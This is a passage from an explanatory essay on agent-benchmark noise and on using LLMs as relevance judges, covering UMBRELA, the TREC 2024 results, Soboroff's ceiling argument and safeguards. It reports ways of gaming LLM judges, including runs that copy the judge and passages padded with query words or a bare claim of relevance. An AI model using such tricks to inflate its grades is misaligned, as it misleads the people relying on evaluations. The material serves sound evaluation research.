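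These estimates are rough, because most of the nine benchmarks had results from only two or three wrappers. They also concern rankings, and Hardy and colleagues found absolute scores less reliable on every benchmark. A company buying a finished agent can ignore the problem, because it will use the wrapper that was tested. A safety team should try several wrappers, because an attacker may choose a better one.

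### The computer the agent runs on

The computer an agent runs on can also change its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, with six settings for computing resources. The score was six points higher with no limit than with the benchmark's recommended amounts strictly enforced.

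The extra resources mainly prevented crashes, up to about three times the recommended amounts. The share of tasks that failed because of the test equipment fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score barely changed because the agent would have failed most of those tasks anyway. Above that level, the agent began to solve tasks it previously couldn't. On one statistics task, some models start by installing a large set of standard tools, which uses up the memory under a tight limit, while others write the mathematics from scratch and need far less. A tight limit favours the second approach, so two evaluators with different computers might rank the same models differently.

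The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times as much memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Equipment problems can also remove tasks from a test. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks when it tested o3 and o4-mini, according to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*.

An agent benchmark can also change without being edited, because its tasks download software from the internet. In May 2026 Terminal-Bench (2026) announced repairs to 28 of its 89 tasks. Nine needed repair because outside software had changed since the benchmark came out, and eight because they hadn't allowed enough resources for at least one valid solution. The repairs raised most agents' scores, in one case by 12.1%.

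Starting with version 4.0, Terminal-Bench numbers its releases by what evaluators have to redo. A change in the first number means they must run every agent again, because the tasks or the resources have changed. A change in the second means they can keep the agents' old work but must score it again. If only the third number changes, the old scores remain valid.

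## Using language models to mark the answers

Scoring old work again costs almost nothing when a program does the marking, but it is expensive when people have to read every answer. According to Soboroff, judging a typical TREC track takes six NIST contractors two to four weeks. Evaluators in IR and AI have therefore begun to use LLM judges, which are large language models that grade documents or answers. IR researchers can compare these judges with decades of human judgements, but the researchers disagree about what the comparisons show.

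### How UMBRELA grades a passage

UMBRELA is a free LLM judge that Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues introduced in *UMBRELA* (2024). It reproduces a method that Microsoft developed for its Bing search engine. The program takes one query and one passage at a time, inserts them into a fixed set of instructions, and sends the text to a language model. The instructions define four grades:

| Grade | Meaning |
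|---|---|
| 0 | The passage has nothing to do with the query |
| 1 | It seems related but contains no part of an answer |
| 2 | It contains at least part of an answer, but the answer is unclear or buried in other material |
| 3 | It is devoted to the query and contains at least part of an answer |

The model has to consider what the searcher probably wanted, then how well the passage matches that and how trustworthy the passage is. It returns a single number, which UMBRELA stores as a relevance judgement. Researchers can then calculate nDCG or any other measure as usual.

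One real query UMBRELA has graded is "why disability insurance is a smart investment". A list of insurers' phone numbers would probably get a 1, a long personal finance guide with one paragraph on the subject might get a 2, and an article arguing for buying a policy would get a 3.

### Agreement with searchers at Bing

The best evidence for LLM judges comes from comparing them with the people who did the searching. *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2023) describes how Bing asks employees, contractors and members of the public to rate results for their own searches. These ratings gave the researchers about 2.5 million pairs of results in which the searcher preferred one to the other. They counted a marker as correct on a pair if it gave the preferred result a higher grade.

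| Marker | Accuracy, compared with typical crowd workers | Cost, compared with typical crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Best crowd workers | +19% | 5 times |
| Microsoft employees | +24% | 8 times |
| GPT-4 | +28% | One twentieth |

GPT-4 was slightly more accurate than Microsoft's employees at 1/160 of the cost. Bing has used language models for most of its offline testing since late 2022. The data are private, so outsiders can't check the figures. Microsoft's team also chose the instructions that worked best in its own experiments, which can inflate accuracy through luck, but with millions of pairs luck can't have added much.

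The wording of the instructions strongly affects how well a model agrees with human assessors. The researchers tested 32 versions on 3,000 judged documents from Robust04, and measured agreement with TREC's assessors using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.64. Asking for separate scores for topic and trustworthiness raised it by 0.21 on average, but asking the model to imagine several human raters lowered it by 0.13.

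They then paraphrased the best version 42 times without changing its meaning, and kappa still ranged from 0.50 to 0.72. They could see no reason why some paraphrases did better. For comparison, two groups of trained human assessors in an earlier study had a kappa of 0.52. A single published figure for an LLM judge's accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how the same model would do with slightly different instructions.

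Evaluators can safely choose the prompt's wording if they have some human judgements. When the researchers split the documents into random halves 1,000 times, the paraphrase that did best on one half also beat the original wording on the other half 989 times.

### UMBRELA against NIST's assessors

TREC tested UMBRELA in 2024 in a track on systems that search for passages and write an answer from them. Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues analysed the search part of the track, for which 19 teams submitted 77 runs, in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024). The organisers took 301 queries from Bing's logs shortly before the deadline, so no language model could have trained on the judgements.

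NIST's assessors judged 27 of the queries in the traditional way, reading about 9,000 passages. UMBRELA, running on GPT-4o, graded the same passages and then those for the other queries, about 108,000 in all. On the 27 shared queries, Kendall's tau between the ranking of runs based on UMBRELA's grades and the ranking based on the assessors' was 0.89 for nDCG over the first 20 results and 0.94 over the first 100. For comparison, Thomas and colleagues cite a tau of 0.94 from Voorhees's work on rankings based on different human assessors.

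On single queries, the average tau over the first 20 results was only 0.55. When the researchers averaged scores over nine randomly chosen queries, tau was 0.77. Averaging over 27 queries evidently cancelled out much of UMBRELA's error. The judge is therefore unreliable for deciding which system did better on a particular query.

UMBRELA also gave more passages a grade above 0 than the assessors did, with an average of 225 per query compared with about 157. Some differences came from how each judge interpreted the query. For a query about disposing of electronic devices, UMBRELA gave the top grade to a page on recycling batteries and light bulbs, but the assessor marked it as not relevant.

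In other cases UMBRELA seems to have been right. One query was about why cancer rates are higher on the east coast, presumably of the United States. The assessor gave the top grade to a page about people of Eastern European Jewish heritage, and UMBRELA gave it 0. In another case, a page described the Roman general Marius through clues without naming him. UMBRELA identified him, but the assessor marked the page as not relevant.

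Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that UMBRELA can replace manual judgements for ranking runs in tests like TREC. Soboroff co-wrote the paper, although he had already argued publicly against LLM judges.

### Trouble among the best systems

Clarke and Dietz (2024) soon objected to this conclusion in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*. They pointed out that the overall tau was high partly because some runs were so poor that any judge would put them near the bottom. Among the 20 runs that people rated highest, tau was only 0.51, which means that UMBRELA and people ordered about a quarter of the pairs differently. People ranked UMBRELA's top run fifth, and UMBRELA ranked people's top run sixth.

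This matters because researchers usually want to show that a new method beats the best existing one. But 27 queries are few for separating runs this close, and two human assessors might also have disagreed about which runs were best. Parry and colleagues found that some of the best systems moved most in the rankings when the human assessors changed. Nobody had a second person judge the TREC 2024 queries, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement was due to UMBRELA.

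Clarke's team had better evidence from a run it had designed to exploit an LLM judge. The team merged the top 20 results from 15 ordinary searches and had GPT-4o grade them, then had it order the highest-graded passages by comparing them in pairs. UMBRELA, the official judge, used the same model with different instructions, so the run imitated it only approximately. The run ranked fifth when UMBRELA did the grading and 28th when people did.

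The team's other run took the track's standard baseline and reordered its results by an LLM's grades. This raised the baseline from ninth place to fourth when people did the marking, and from seventh to third when UMBRELA did. So putting a judge inside a search system can improve the system, and honest developers have good reason to do this.

To simulate everyone doing this, Clarke and Dietz then reordered the results of every run by UMBRELA's own grades. The runs consistently improved according to the human judgements. But when UMBRELA scored the reordered runs, twelve of them got an nDCG above 0.95, while the same twelve scored between 0.68 and 0.72 on the human judgements. Tau among the top 60 runs fell from 0.84 to 0.63. Among the top five it was −0.40, which means that seven of the ten pairs were in the opposite order.

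The simulation is a worst case, since real developers won't all copy the same judge exactly. Milder versions of the problem are likely because developers often train search systems on grades from a language model.

LLM judges also agree with one another more than they agree with people. *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* (Keller, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study by Fröbe and others that found a high level of agreement among language models. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (Arabzadeh and Clarke, 2025) describes an experiment in which seven research groups applied their own LLM judges to the same documents, and none had a kappa above 0.45 with the human judgements. Agreement among judges from several companies is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

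Language-model judges can also share weaknesses that people don't have. Arabzadeh and Clarke report that adding the query's words to an irrelevant passage, or just a statement that the passage is relevant, can lead a language model to mark it relevant.

### The ceiling argument

Soboroff's objection is more basic, and it would apply even if nobody tried to exploit the judge. His argument goes like this:

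1. A judge and a search system do the same job, because both predict which documents are relevant.
2. The scoring treats the judge's predictions as the truth, so a system that matches them perfectly gets full marks and no system can get more.
3. A system that is better than the judge must sometimes disagree with it.
4. The scoring counts each of those disagreements as the system's mistake.
5. A system that is better than the judge therefore scores less than full marks, and less than a copy of the judge.

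Soboroff adds that the judge model will almost certainly be part of some of the systems under test. When a better model comes out, it will look worse than the old one.

Suppose we count how many of a system's top ten documents are relevant. One system copies the judge and returns ten documents that the judge accepts, though only eight are relevant. Another returns ten relevant documents, but the judge rejects two. A third is no better than the copy but makes mistakes of its own:

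| System | Documents really relevant | Documents the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the judge | 8 | 10 |
| Better than the judge | 10 | 8 |
| As good as the copy, with different mistakes | 8 | 6.8 on average |

The last figure is based on the assumption that the judge accepts 80% of relevant documents and 20% of irrelevant ones, which gives 6.4 + 0.4 = 6.8. The better system scores lower than the copy but still scores higher than the third system, as it should.

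More generally, suppose the judge wrongly accepts a share a of irrelevant documents and wrongly rejects a share b of relevant ones. If a share p of a system's documents are relevant, then

expected score = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

This rises with p as long as a and b add up to less than 1. A judge can therefore rank systems that are all better than it is, provided its mistakes affect them equally.

The ceiling argument is sound for absolute scores, where a perfect system gets 8 out of 10. It applies to rankings only if some of the competing systems share the judge's mistakes. This is plausible for LLM judges, because many search systems use the same few models.

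A 2001 experiment by Soboroff and two colleagues shows what can happen to systems that differ from the answer key. They chose documents at random from TREC's pools and treated them as the relevant ones. The best systems then looked as bad as the worst. Two other researchers later explained that the random key in effect favoured documents that many systems had found. The best systems did badly because they found good documents that the others had missed.

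#### The reply

Soboroff accepts that human assessors also impose a ceiling, because they make mistakes and a second assessor's choices would score less than full marks against the first's. Parry and colleagues put this ceiling at an nDCG@10 of about 0.81 on one collection.

Thomas and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the Bing study, build on this in their 2026 paper on validity. They argue that a disagreement between an LLM judge and a human assessor doesn't by itself show which of them is wrong. To find out, an evaluator has to compare both with the judgements of the people who needed the information. At Bing, that comparison favoured the language model.

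The reply is partly right about the TREC 2024 results. In earlier TRECs, the assessors usually wrote the topics they judged, so they knew what they wanted. In 2024, the queries came from Bing's logs and the assessors picked the ones that interested them, so they had to infer what the searcher wanted, as UMBRELA did. When a run ranks fifth with one judge and 28th with the other, we don't know what the original searchers would have thought of it.

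But the reply doesn't justify using a judge that the systems have copied. A run that sorts its results by UMBRELA's grades gets a nearly perfect score from UMBRELA whether or not those grades are accurate, so the score is no longer evidence of the run's quality.

Thomas and colleagues recognise this danger, and say that the evaluation has to predict what searchers want better than the system does. It used to have this advantage because an assessor had days and a full description of what the searcher wanted, while a search engine had less than a second and a few keywords. Alaofi, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Information Retrieval Evaluation*, suggest keeping the advantage by treating an LLM judge as "slow search", in which a large model that is too slow to answer live queries would mark a faster one. This works until computers become fast enough for developers to put the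 slow model into the product.

### Safeguards

Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, list 14 ways in which an LLM judge can mislead researchers, with a test and a safeguard for each. The authors include both critics and users of LLM judges. These are some of their suggestions:

| Risk | How to detect it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Systems contain the judge or something like it | Compare the judge's ranking of those systems with people's | Use a different judge, and keep people involved |
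| The judge favours text from its own model family | Count how often it prefers systems built on that family | Let several judges vote, leaving out any that are related to the system |
| People approve the judge's grades without thinking | Compare their grades with those of people who hadn't seen the judge's | Plant wrong grades and reward people who catch them |
| The company behind the judge changes the model | Repeat the comparison with people for each version | Keep checking every year |

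Dietz and colleagues also recommend comparing individual grades as well as system rankings. They cite a study of chatbots in which an automatic measure ranked the systems exactly as people did, although its correlation with people's individual ratings could be as low as 0.12. Errors in individual grades may cancel out in the rankings of one generation of systems but not the next.

Two of their suggestions conflict. They want organisers to hide which judge and instructions they use, so that developers can't tune their systems to them. But they also want the best judges to be open, so that other researchers can reproduce the results. An organiser could do both by publishing the judge after the deadline and using a new one in the next round. Scores from different rounds would then be harder to compare.

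#### Telling the judge what the searcher wanted

UMBRELA is usually given only the query, whereas a traditional TREC assessor also had a paragraph explaining what would count as relevant. Keller and colleagues had language models write such descriptions for queries that lacked them, and then use the descriptions to judge documents from three TREC collections. Without a description, the models marked many more documents relevant and their judgments agreed less with people's. The generated descriptions helped even when they were not very similar to those TREC's assessors had written.

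This improvement takes little work, but some versions need examples of documents that people have already judged. The method also can't recover what the original searcher had in mind, so a wrong guess in the description will affect every grade for that query.

#### Training a judge for each topic

*Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate copy of monoT5, a small ranking model, for each topic, using one assessor's judgements. Each copy learns what that assessor counts as relevant to that topic and is useless for anything else, so nobody can turn it into a general search engine.

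On the passage collection from TREC's 2020 Deep Learning track, these copies agreed with the human judgements at 0.81 to 0.88, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Five general language models given written instructions reached 0.32 to 0.58. The copies also ranked systems more accurately. Their advantage was clear when the researchers scored the first 50 results, but small and not always significant when they scored the first ten.

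The method needs roughly 100 to 200 human judgements per topic, so it can extend an existing test but can't create one from nothing. The copies also reproduce the assessor's opinions, including any mistakes. Someone evaluating an AI system could train a marker in the same way for an essay question once people had graded a few hundred answers, but the marker might misjudge an answer unlike those it was trained on.

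#### Sharing the work with people

TREC 2024 also tried two ways of combining human assessors with UMBRELA. In one, UMBRELA removed the passages it graded 0, and the assessors judged the rest without seeing its grades. In the other, the assessors saw the grades and could change them. Both cut the number of passages people had to read by about 40%. Upadhyay and colleagues found that neither method produced rankings noticeably closer to the fully manual ones than UMBRELA alone did, and concluded that the extra human work had no obvious benefit.

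The comparison was unfair to the mixed methods, though. UMBRELA and the fully manual assessors had judged the same 27 queries, but each mixed method covered a separate set of about 30. Changing the queries changes the ranking of runs even when the judging method stays the same. If the mixed methods still matched the manual ranking as well as UMBRELA did, the human work may have helped after all. A fair test would use the same queries for every method, with different people judging under each.

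Assessors who see UMBRELA's grades are probably influenced by them. On single queries, the average tau between UMBRELA and assessors who saw its grades was 0.72, compared with 0.55 for assessors who worked independently. The two groups judged different queries, which may explain part of the gap. Hiding the grades avoids this influence, but assessors still never see relevant passages that UMBRELA has wrongly removed.

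### Marking models that are better than the marker

The ceiling is a practical concern with frontier models, because on some subjects few people can tell whether the models' answers are right. Soboroff exempts standardised exams from the argument. A language model can do better than most people on such an exam, and its score will show this, because the people taking the exam didn't write the answer key.

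By the same reasoning, a weaker model can mark a stronger one if it has information the stronger one lacks. Suppose a mathematics problem takes an expert a week and the answer is 14. A small model with the answer key only has to recognise that "fourteen" is the same number. Without the key, it would have to solve the problem itself.

When the marker has no such advantage, it can make two kinds of mistake. It may reject a correct answer because it can't follow the reasoning, or accept a wrong one because the explanation is convincing. An evaluator who knows how often each happens can correct the score by turning the earlier formula around:

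true share correct = (reported share − a) / (1 − a − b)

If a judge marks 78% of a model's answers correct, but accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of correct ones, the corrected score is 80%. But suppose the evaluator measured those error rates on an older model whose mistakes were obvious, and the judge accepts 30% of the new model's subtler mistakes. The corrected score is then 74%. As models improve, evaluators have to measure the judge's error rates again on each new model's answers.

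They could do this by having experts check a random sample in detail. Planting errors in correct answers, a form of the controlled degradation used to test validity, takes less work. But the planted errors may be easier to spot than the model's own.

#### Judges that prefer their own writing

Dietz and colleagues report that language models tend to grade text more highly when it resembles their own output. GPT-4, for example, may give higher grades to answers from systems built on GPT-4 even when people see no difference in quality.

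This bias is hard to measure without knowing which answers are better. Suppose models A and B answer the same 1,000 questions. A judge built on A prefers A's answer 60% of the time, and a judge built on B prefers A's answer 48% of the time. At least one judge is probably biased, but we can't tell which. Averaging the two rates gives 54%, which is right only if the judges' biases are equal and opposite. A judge from a third company may help, although Dietz and colleagues warn that many models were trained on much of the same text and may share some of the bias.

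Valence, a company that makes an AI coach for workplace problems, found that a judge of this kind overestimated the quality of its coaching. It now uses different models to write the advice and to grade it, and checks the grades against human ones.

#### Rubrics written by experts

For questions with no single correct answer, an expert can write a rubric that lists the points a good answer should make. An LLM judge then decides only whether the answer makes each point. This requires less knowledge than judging the whole answer, and other people can check each decision.

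But a rubric also limits the score, because it gives no credit for good points its writer left out. Suppose a doctor lists ten points that a reply to a patient should cover. Model A covers nine of them. Model B covers seven and adds three equally important points from a trial the doctor hasn't read about. A scores 9 and B scores 7, although B made more good points. This is the same problem as with the unjudged document d9, and pooling suggests a remedy. Before scoring, experts could read answers from several models and from other doctors, without knowing who wrote them, and add any good points missing from the list. With B's three extra points on the list, B would lead by 10 to 9.

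A rubric that only gives credit also encourages long answers, since a model loses no points for adding doubtful claims. The doctor writing the rubric would need to include deductions for dangerous statements.

Dietz and colleagues add that a secret rubric gives little protection if a language model can guess its contents. They suggest having a model write its own version and checking how much the ranking changes. If it hardly changes, developers could tune their models to the guessed rubric almost as well as to the real one.

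#### Answers that don't need a judge

The ceiling disappears when a program can check the answer exactly, as it can with prime factors or a formal proof. A frontier model can then be far better than the people who built the test and still get full marks.

Some evaluators also create questions whose answers they know in advance. Dietz and colleagues describe how Canva, a design software company, tests search over private files that its engineers aren't allowed to read. A language model invents a document, several similar ones, and a query that somebody might type to find the first document again. The engineers know which document the search should return, so nobody has to judge the results. They confirm any improvement in experiments with real users, because invented queries may be easier or harder than the ones people type.

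Many important tasks have no such check. A program can verify that a proof is valid, but not that the theorem is worth proving or that a student would understand the explanation. Evaluators can use tasks with checkable answers to measure how often an LLM judge accepts a wrong answer, but they can't assume that it accepts bad legal opinions or research plans equally often.
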